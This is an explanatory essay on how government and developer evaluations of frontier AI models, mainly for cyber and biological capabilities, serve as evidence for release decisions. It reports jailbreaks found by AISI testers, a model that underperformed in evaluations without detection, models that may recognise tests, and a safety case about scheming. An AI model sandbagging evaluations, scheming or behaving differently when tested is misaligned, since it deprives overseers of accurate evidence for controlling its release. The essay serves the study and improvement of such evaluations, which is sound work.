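# Government evaluations of frontier AI models as evidence for release decisions

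## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what the results are used for

The British and American governments test the most capable AI models, often before public release, and the European Union has the legal power to do the same. The testers measure how well a model breaks into computer networks, how much it could help someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon, and how much effort it takes to get past its refusals. Developers and officials use the results when making release decisions, also called disclosure decisions, about whether a model becomes available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. It is often unclear how far a test result can support such a decision, because the tests rarely measure exactly what the decision depends on.

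In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report on a model from the American company Anthropic. AISI reported that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. In three of ten attempts, it took over an entire simulated company network. But the networks had no active defenders, human or automated, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

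An official advising on wider access can conclude fairly firmly from AISI's test, as AISI itself stated, that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has got it onto the network. AISI's admission about well-defended systems is harder to use, because it doesn't establish whether such systems are safe or in danger. The test provides slight evidence about them, since a model that failed against an unguarded network would be unlikely to succeed against a guarded one, and Mythos Preview did not fail. AISI did not quantify the strength of that evidence. Whether the gap matters also depends on which systems the official is worried about. The April report is close to direct evidence about small firms with old software, but far from direct evidence about a bank with a security team on shift all night.

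### The government evaluators

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In November 2026, examples included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz counted among that month's new models in *AI #195*. EU law uses a broader category, the general-purpose AI model. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* covers models that have "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of tasks.

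The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). That goodwill is not always enough. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI did not regain access for 17 days. When Bloomberg asked the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, how long the new arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

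The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it was called CAISSI, and its full name included "Super Intelligence", the term President Trump has directed the federal government to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News's *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It too depends on developers' consent, because it works through voluntary agreements under the mandate described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In May 2026 it still had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

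Only the EU's AI Office can compel access to models. It is part of the European Commission and has more than 125 staff, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, the Commission may demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and a provider that refuses faces a fine. This power took effect on 2 August 2026. A more detailed regulation from July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), lets the Commission also demand the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The AI Office may use these powers to check whether a provider complies with the law, if documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk. The powers apply to investigations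 of particular models and do not create a routine test that every model must pass before it goes on sale.

### What there is to decide

In 2026, developers and governments used options beyond releasing a model or withholding it.

- General release, to anyone who signs up. OpenAI did this with its model GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the company relied on the model to refuse worrying cyber requests from ordinary users, and accepted such requests only from people it had vetted.
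- Staged release, to a few users first and more later. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government, which had asked for the limit. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), called this the first time the government had made such a request of an American AI company before a launch.
- Vetted users only, with no date for anyone else. Anthropic offers its Mythos models this way. Mythos 5 went to cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and access to its successor Mythos 5.1 stayed with "a small set of vetted organizations", in the words of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.
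- Delay. Anthropic at first held that no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release of a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Less than three months later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Delay can also come with a government review: an executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a framework in which developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before its broader release.
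- Withdrawal. Within days of Fable 5's launch the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline, according to Fortune (2026). It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

A developer can combine these options. On the same day in June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with its safeguards on and Mythos 5 to a small group with some of the safeguards lifted. Asking whether a model is safe to release therefore requires specifying the kind of release, and evidence about one kind may be useless for another. The case for the general release of GPT-5.5 depended on OpenAI's safeguards, while the case for a vetted release depends much more on who the users are and how well the company guards their accounts. Only a developer that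 runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it. Once a company has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, so any evidence that is to inform the decision must exist before publication.

The testers seldom decide whether a model is released. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement of AISI's first trends report, describes the report as data for decision makers and says it makes no policy recommendations. The developer usually decides, and Shakeel Hashim objected in Transformer that a company can let a government test its model and then has no obligation to act on the results. Governments can also intervene directly, as the United States did with its order against Anthropic. In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off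 the market after a preliminary finding that the provider broke the AI Act.

### Releasing a model and publishing what it can do

The decision to release a model is separate from the decision to publish what the government found out about it. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing, and the instruction did not settle whether any model would be released to the public.

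In April, by contrast, AISI published an account of what Mythos Preview could do, even though hardly anyone outside a few organisations could use the model. AISI had a reason to publish whether or not the model was released, because it expected more models with the same abilities and wanted companies to update their software and tighten their access controls in the meantime. But a precise account of which attacks worked may help the next attacker, and this risk usually worries a security agency more than a research institute.

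The public record includes only some government evaluations. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The lack of a public report on a model is therefore weak evidence that no government has tested it, and even weaker evidence that a test found nothing.

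### The basic kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. For example, testers might ask a model to find and exploit a flaw in server software. They would use a version that no longer refuses such requests, because a refusal wouldn't show whether the model could do the task. NIST says developers often supply CAISI with models altered in this way.

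A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, for example, its testers found a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it then dealt with the problem, but AISI could not verify the final configuration. These defences have improved. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in late 2025 that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The testers had still eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

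The two kinds of test measure different things, so one can give a worrying result while the other gives a reassuring one. A model can be very dangerous with its safeguards off but fairly safe with them on, or it can have weak safeguards but little dangerous capability for them to block.

Capability evaluations in cybersecurity take two main forms, capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained exercise in which the model must find a hidden piece of text, the flag. For example, the model might have to retrieve a secret phrase from the database of a small website with a faulty login page. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. Each task tests only one or two skills, while a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines. Testers therefore also build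 cyber ranges, which are simulated networks on which the model attempts a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Any such score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best through tools, prompts, time and computing budget. AISI measured the computing budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and allowed up to 100 million per attempt on its range. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Had AISI stopped at 10 million, as it did with some older models, Mythos Preview would have looked weaker. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

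### Admissibility and weight

Lawyers have a distinction that is useful at this point. Before a court considers how convincing a piece of evidence is, it asks whether anyone may consider it at all. That is the question of admissibility. How much the evidence counts, once it is in, is the question of its weight. A witness who saw a robber at night from across a wide road may testify, and the jury may make very little of it. A confession that the police obtained by torture stays out in English and American courts, even if every word of it is true. Strong evidence can be inadmissible and admissible evidence can be nearly worthless. (Courts in Germany and France exclude less and leave more to the judge's own assessment, so the two-stage scheme is a choice that a legal system makes.)

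An admissibility condition is a requirement that an evaluation must meet before a release decision may rest on it. If a government required testers to have examined the same safeguards that the public will get, AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would not count as evidence about the launched product, because OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards. Without that condition, an official would give the finding less weight because OpenAI says it repaired the defences, but would keep some doubt about the repair because they had failed once within six hours. This second approach uses more of the available evidence, but it also makes it easy for a hurried or biased official to discount unwelcome results. The main advantage of a condition is that a government can set it before the results come in.

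Setting a condition for government tests but not for the developer's tests would make the evidence worse. If AISI's finding had been excluded, the remaining evidence on GPT-5.5's safeguards would have been OpenAI's own statement that its outside testers had confirmed the repair.

Both properties also depend on the claim that a result is used to support. A rule requiring cyber ranges to have active defenders would reasonably exclude the April report as proof of what Mythos Preview can do to a well-guarded bank. Applying the same rule to claims about small firms with poor security would exclude the best evidence available.

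The reasoning from a test to a decision has several steps. Somebody states a claim, for instance that Mythos Preview can take over a company network without human help. Testers choose a task to represent the claim and run some version of the model on it under some budget. Somebody then uses the result to decide who gets the model. Any of these steps can fail even if the others are sound. The developer may change the model after the test, or the simulated network may be too easy. The model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, and ten attempts may be too few. Nobody can say which of these faults matters, or how much, until the claim is written down.

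## Stating the claim that the result must support

How strongly a test result supports a claim depends on the claim. AISI's April test of Mythos Preview supports a claim about small, poorly defended firms much better than one about a well-defended bank, and it has no bearing on whether the model could help someone make nerve gas.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe the same problem in software that judges people. An employer has a system that accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. The system gives an applicant a low score, and the employer concludes that she isn't diligent and rejects her. But people also leave jobs because of bad working conditions or better offers, so even an accurate prediction doesn't measure diligence. They propose a "Validity Case", in which the institution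 writes down the claim, the evidence, the limits of its application, and what will follow if the evidence falls short, such as a narrower use or withdrawal of the claim. They had hiring and medicine in mind, but the procedure suits frontier models equally well.

### A claim that a test could refute

No test could refute the claim that a model is "dangerous at hacking", because every result is compatible with it. A testable version names an actor, a target, the resources available and a success rate. Here is an invented example:

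> A criminal with no hacking training and one stolen employee password can use the model to take control of a 200-computer company network that has a security team on call. The criminal succeeds in at least one attempt in ten, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Changing any part of the claim changes what a tester has to do. If the actor is a state's hacking unit, the test should measure whether the model adds anything to what the unit can already do. If the criminal has no password, the test must start outside the network. The success rate matters because attackers differ in how often they can try. One success in a hundred is enough for a gang that can easily attack a thousand firms, but not for a spy who gets a single chance.

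Developers' own thresholds are usually vaguer than this. OpenAI classifies its models under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, defines the High level in cybersecurity, and its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical level above it. A model reaches either level by meeting at least one of two conditions. The table shows the first condition for each level next to AISI's result.

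| Part of the claim | AISI on Mythos Preview | OpenAI's High level | OpenAI's Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The model, on testers' instructions | The model, automating a whole attack | The model, "without human intervention" |
| Target | Small simulated company network, no defenders | "Reasonably hardened targets" | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Resources | Network access, 100 million tokens per attempt | None given | None given |
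| Success rate | 3 of 10 attempts | None given | None given |

A result like AISI's could not establish either level, because AISI's range was not a hardened target. It is also hard to say what result would. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether a model that succeeded in three of ten attempts against a hardened network had met OpenAI's threshold. Some vagueness is unavoidable, since nobody can list every hardened system in advance, but testers can write down before the first run which network they will use and how many successes will be enough.

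### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A rule-in claim is that a model has a dangerous capability, and a rule-out claim is that it lacks one. One genuine success can be enough to rule a capability in. To rule it out, testers must be confident that no prompt, tool or extra budget within the terms of the claim would produce a success, though they can try only some of them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats this as a general difference between mainstream AI research, where researchers show what a system can do, and safety research, where they have to show that there are things nobody can make it do.

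How strongly a result supports a claim about a model's abilities depends a lot on whether the test is easier or harder than reality. Failing an easier test is strong evidence that the model lacks the real-world ability, but passing is only weak evidence that the model has that ability. Someone who can't swim a length of a heated pool can't swim the English Channel, but neither can most people who can swim a length. The reverse holds for a test harder than reality. A model that breaks into a network whose defenders know when the attack will come can very probably break into an ordinary company's network, but a model that fails might still be able to break into the company's.

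OpenAI used easy tests in this way for GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessors. It had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required the same three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently. It tested for these skills with capture-the-flag tasks, a cyber range, and CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. OpenAI's range, like AISI's, had no defences or monitoring that might disrupt the model. OpenAI therefore considered excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test, and OpenAI used this, together with other evidence, to rule out the High level for them.

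Failure has this force only if the testers got the best out of the model and the model failed at the part that matters. Mythos Preview could not finish "Cooling Tower", a second range on which the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests attacks on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that it is bad at attacking operational technology.

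Many tests are easier than reality in one way and harder in another. For example, AISI's ranges had no defenders, which helped the model, but the token limit held it back.

### How far a result should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours a claim. It is the probability of getting the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting the same result if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by the ratio:

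odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a model can beat a defended network, and testers try the model on an undefended one. Assume that a model able to beat a defended network would succeed on this easier one 95% of the time, and that a model unable to do so would still succeed 60% of the time. (All the numbers are illustrative.) If the model succeeds, the official should multiply the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the estimate from 20% to about 28%. If it fails, the official should multiply the odds by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth, which lowers the estimate to about 3%.

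The next table repeats the calculation for two other invented tests, always starting from 20%.

| Test | Success if it can beat a defended network | Success if it cannot | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, good elicitation | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Undefended network, poor elicitation | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Network with unusually good defenders | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

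Poor elicitation makes a failure almost uninformative but hardly weakens the evidence from a success. People most often forget the figure in the third column. If only 20% of the less capable models could take an undefended network, success in the first row would raise the official's belief to 54% instead of 28%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about attempts to get harmful output from a model. An attack that works 90% of the time on safe and unsafe models alike cannot distinguish them. If it works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine.

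A second test adds less than the formula suggests if it resembles the first. A model that has taken over one undefended network will probably take over another, whether or not it could cope with defenders, so a second success should barely change the official's view. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) therefore gives further evidence more weight the more surprising or different it is, given the evidence already in hand.

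*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports how six reviewers assessed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if that claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in use. They gave no numerical likelihood ratios in their main text because the inputs were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was about whether the tasks measured the right thing.

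Those are good reasons not to publish a ratio of 1.58, but weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether, because calling the result "weak confirmation" relies on the same guesses without stating them. An official can try a range of percentages and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the official should investigate the guess that changes it.

### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want such guesses out in the open. The two researchers, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue that any case for safety built on evaluations of an existing model makes at least three assumptions:

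- The evaluators have thought of every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- The test tasks are good proxies, meaning that a model which fails them could not do the dangerous thing by some other route.
- The evaluators have elicited the model's full abilities, or at least everything an attacker could elicit.

Forecasts about the next model need more assumptions, such as that milder warning signs will appear early enough before the dangerous ability for someone to act. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions with a justification for each, unless publication would help attackers, and that outside experts review them. Regulation could then halt development if a test shows unacceptable danger or the justifications are inadequate.

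Reviewers of DeepMind's argument, for example, challenged its assumption that a scheming model would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without anyone hiding anything. If severe harm needs only a privileged position and a lapse in ordinary controls, a model could be dangerous even if it failed every stealth test.

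A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), argues that success on a task conclusively sets a lower bound on a model's capability, but failure sets no upper bound. Its best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in a security benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

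Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse. To test whether criminals could misuse a model, testers need only be better than the criminals at eliciting its abilities, and they can have advantages that criminals lack, such as a version without safety training. This advantage mostly disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable standard for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human has found, or might deliberately do badly on the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra has since reported that the model could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to do so.

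Kaur accepts many criticisms of safety tests but rejects the conclusion that the tests are nearly worthless. Suppose testers want to know whether a model produces harmful output for one prompt in 100 or one in 200, and 520 prompts produce none. By Kaur's formula, this result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result cuts the odds by less than a quarter. Finding no problem can therefore be good evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about rare catastrophic ones. The formula assumes roughly independent trials, which is doubtful if the model recognises the test and adopts one policy for all 520 prompts.

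Kaur's reply works for the frequency of bad behaviour under a fixed method of testing. It doesn't answer the GPT-4 Turbo example, where the method itself was poor. The same problem casts doubt on the 95% in the worked example above, which assumes that a capable model would fail only one time in twenty. Barnett and Thiergart are right that nobody can derive this number from first principles, but testers can gather evidence about it, for example by having a second team try to beat the first team's score. A model's failure deserves more weight if several teams have tried and failed to raise its score.

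A duty to declare assumptions seems clearly worthwhile, but the duty to halt is a much larger step. Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, especially for models that act on their own, so a strict version of their rule would stop the development of high-risk models as soon as it took effect. That policy may be defensible, but it depends on who should bear the burden of proof.

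### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Doubt leads to stronger safeguards or a delay if the developer must show that a model lacks a capability, but to release on ordinary terms if someone else must show that the model has it.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it applied its safeguards for High cyber capability because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model had done so, but the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI follows the same principle in scoring. When it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts a refusal as a success, since a model that declines to answer a question may well know the answer. The difference between reaching a level and failing to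 rule it out is easily lost in public statements. Fortune (2026) quoted a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

The change of category also followed small changes in some scores. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag tasks. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for the older model. OpenAI had found that the older model lacked consistency.

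On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and resolved a similar doubt the other way. One of its thresholds, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, relying mainly on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, confirms in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this conclusion rested primarily on the survey. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but thought the system for deciding on it had broken down.

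The choice made little practical difference for AI R&D-4, which would have required two safeguards. Anthropic already had the first, a security standard, and because of the uncertainty it prepared the second, a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The burden mattered more for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that its rule-out of the next threshold there was "less clear" than it would like, but it kept its existing level of protection, ASL-3. In 2025, by contrast, it had applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the level of help with weapons that ASL-3 is meant for, according to a summary of that model's *System card*. In February 2026, Transformer's *Going in blind* quoted a warning from METR's Chris Painter that better tests might come too late.

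OpenAI's claim about Astra changed from a doubt to a positive finding. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter security rules, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. By 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

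The evidence for that conclusion came from harder tests. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new benchmark from 20 recent ones. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. Success against such targets is good evidence for a rule-in claim, but the published examples are narrower than the definition, which requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, or novel attacks from start to finish on hardened targets.

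Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was dangerous without safeguards, its case for release depended on showing that the safeguards were good enough. That is close to a rule-out claim and has the same difficulties. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but a safety claim must also cover the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse. For those, OpenAI relies on further layers such as automated filters and monitoring.

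### Whether precaution makes the evidence irrelevant

If "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger the safeguards, it may be unclear why anyone should keep testing. OpenAI imposed its August pauses before it had the evidence it published in September, so the pauses cannot have been based on that evidence.

Nobody can rule out anything with complete certainty, so a developer who took "cannot rule out" literally would have to treat every model as Critical, including weak ones. In practice the phrase means that the probability is too high to ignore, so somebody has to estimate it. Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including network defense.

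In the worked example, suppose that releasing a capable model without strong safeguards would do harm 20 times as great as the burden of adding them, and that they would prevent all of this harm. The safeguards are then worth having whenever the probability of the capability exceeds 5%. The official who starts at 20% will want them. Success on the undefended network raises the probability to 28%, which does not change the decision. Failure after good elicitation lowers it to 3%, which makes the safeguards unnecessary. Failure after poor elicitation only lowers it to 14%, so they are still needed. A precautionary official should therefore care most about easy tests that a dangerous model would almost never fail. Such tests run out as models improve, as happened with Anthropic's benchmarks for Opus 4.6.

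An authority that had to prove a model dangerous before holding it back would need different tests. If it had to be 80% sure, the undefended network could not provide enough evidence, because even a success there leaves the probability of danger at 28%. The authority would need to see the model succeed against the unusually good defenders, which would put the probability at 88%.

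## Testing the right version of the model, with enough access

All of these estimates depend on the testers running the model people will get, and running it well. A developer gives the testers one saved version for a limited time, with its safeguards on or off, and the testers supply the tools and the computing budget. Poor choices usually make a model look safer than it is, though some make it look more dangerous.

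### Which checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model. Developers often keep training a model after sending a checkpoint to testers, so the version they release may be more capable than the one tested.

Results for Mythos Preview differed between checkpoints. For its April report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early checkpoint, which took over the simulated company network "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished the industrial cyber range "Cooling Tower". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives results for a newer checkpoint. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

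Anthropic's partners had the newer checkpoint, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's partner programme, Project Glasswing, wrote in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that Anthropic had shipped this checkpoint when the programme began. If so, the partners already had a stronger model than the one AISI described in its April report when that report came out. The report's main conclusion still holds, because a better checkpoint can also attack small, weakly defended networks. But anyone reassured by the failure on "Cooling Tower" was relying on a result from a version the partners weren't using.

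With only ten attempts per checkpoint, luck alone would give the newer one a lead this large on "The Last Ones" almost one time in five, even if the two were equally good. The first ever completion of "Cooling Tower" makes luck a less likely explanation, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also describes the newer checkpoint as much stronger. According to Epoch AI, the earlier checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and some people who saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 were relying on benchmark results from that checkpoint. Both checkpoints had the same name, so people disagreed partly because they were talking about different ones.

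GPT-5.5 also has two different published results on AISI's 32-step company network. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, the model completed it in one of ten attempts. In its May post, AISI reported three in ten, without explaining the change. The model version may have changed, or the second set of attempts may have gone better by chance.

Testing an early checkpoint normally makes the finished model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. But if a developer adds most of the safety training late, testing safeguards on an early checkpoint can make the finished model look less safe than it is, because the checkpoint will answer requests that the finished model would refuse.

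SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April. The checkpoints differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on that version. Those results would cover the model people actually use, but would come too late to inform the release decision. A short rerun of the hardest tasks on the final version before launch would at least show whether it completes a cyber range (a simulated network used to test hacking ability) that earlier checkpoints never completed.

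Even identical weights can perform differently in two products. GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but works on a problem along several lines in parallel. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's results as good evidence about Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could matter. One test covered obscure practical knowledge about making biological weapons, and OpenAI's expert baseline was 80%. GPT-5.5 scored below the baseline with refusals excluded, while Pro scored 81.67%. An official who saw only GPT-5.5's score could have wrongly assumed that Pro was below the baseline too.

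### Safeguards on or off

A model's safeguards come in layers. The company trains the model to refuse some requests, uses separate filters to read the conversation and block dangerous answers, and can suspend users who keep making such requests. Testers who remove only one layer for a capability evaluation may still underestimate what the model can do.

OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, one that represented the launch version and one with reduced refusals. SecureBio tested the model with the biological content filters off, but the model's trained refusals remained. On one set of multi-step biology tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. After correcting for refusals, SecureBio judged the model about as capable on those tasks as others already on the market. That correction requires guessing what the model would have done if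 it had answered.

In biology, CAISI found that a reduced-refusal checkpoint of GPT-5.5 showed no broad increase in dangerous capability over a "helpful-only" version of the older GPT-5, meaning one without the usual training to refuse. If the GPT-5.5 checkpoint still held back on some questions, the comparison would make the newer model look safer than it is.

A safeguard evaluation needs every safeguard that users will face to be switched on and set as it will be at launch. The product will look more dangerous than it is if testers leave out a filter, and safer than it is if they test a stricter configuration than the one the company ships.

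### Tools and computing budget

A model can attack a computer only through software tools that someone connects to the model, such as a command line or a web browser. Testers use a program called a scaffold to link the model to these tools and keep it working on the task. For its long-term comparisons, AISI uses a simple scaffold, which it says artificially lowers success rates.

The choice of tools can affect test results even when the model seems to have everything it needs. XBOW, a security company, tested Mythos Preview on software flaws that lay entirely in the code. The Decoder reported that the model's performance fell more when it lost access to the running program than when it lost access to the code. A tester who supplied only the code would have underestimated the model.

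OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 more help when it tried to rule out the Critical level. The model attacked widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, using a research system that could pursue many lines of investigation at once for days. Automated checks separated real exploits from mere crashes. The model found credible flaws but never built a complete working exploit. Because it had this help, its failure is better evidence that it falls below the Critical level than a failure with only a command line would have been.

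Such help can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. People supervised and redirected some of OpenAI's long runs. If one of those runs had succeeded, it would not have shown that the model could do the work "without human intervention", which the definition of Critical requires.

The computing budget has a similar effect, and AISI's three token budgets show why a tester might choose a low one on purpose.

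| Tokens per attempt | What AISI uses the budget for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | Comparing models over time on self-contained cyber tasks | Newer Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time; GPT-5.5 did so on five |
| 50 million | Measuring ability on harder capture-the-flag tasks | GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of expert tasks on a single attempt |
| 100 million | Cyber ranges | Newer Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts |

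AISI uses the lowest token budget to measure a trend in the length of tasks, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a figure for them. Capping tokens keeps old and new models on the same scale, but AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. It also understates the difference between them, because recent models gain the most from extra tokens.

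An official deciding on a release should therefore not use the 2.5-million-token results to estimate what an attacker could achieve. On the sixth long task, GPT-5.5 sometimes failed under that cap but succeeded on every attempt without it. AISI's higher budgets are more relevant, but they didn't reach the models' limits either, since GPT-5.5's results were still improving at 50 million tokens on the separate tasks and at 100 million on the ranges.

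Each result is therefore a lower bound, and the rising curve doesn't show how much more the model could do with a larger budget. A flat curve is more informative. GPT-4o, a much older model, stopped making progress early on "The Last Ones", so the budget probably had little to do with its failure. Testers should publish the whole curve so that officials can read off the result at the budget they think an attacker would have.

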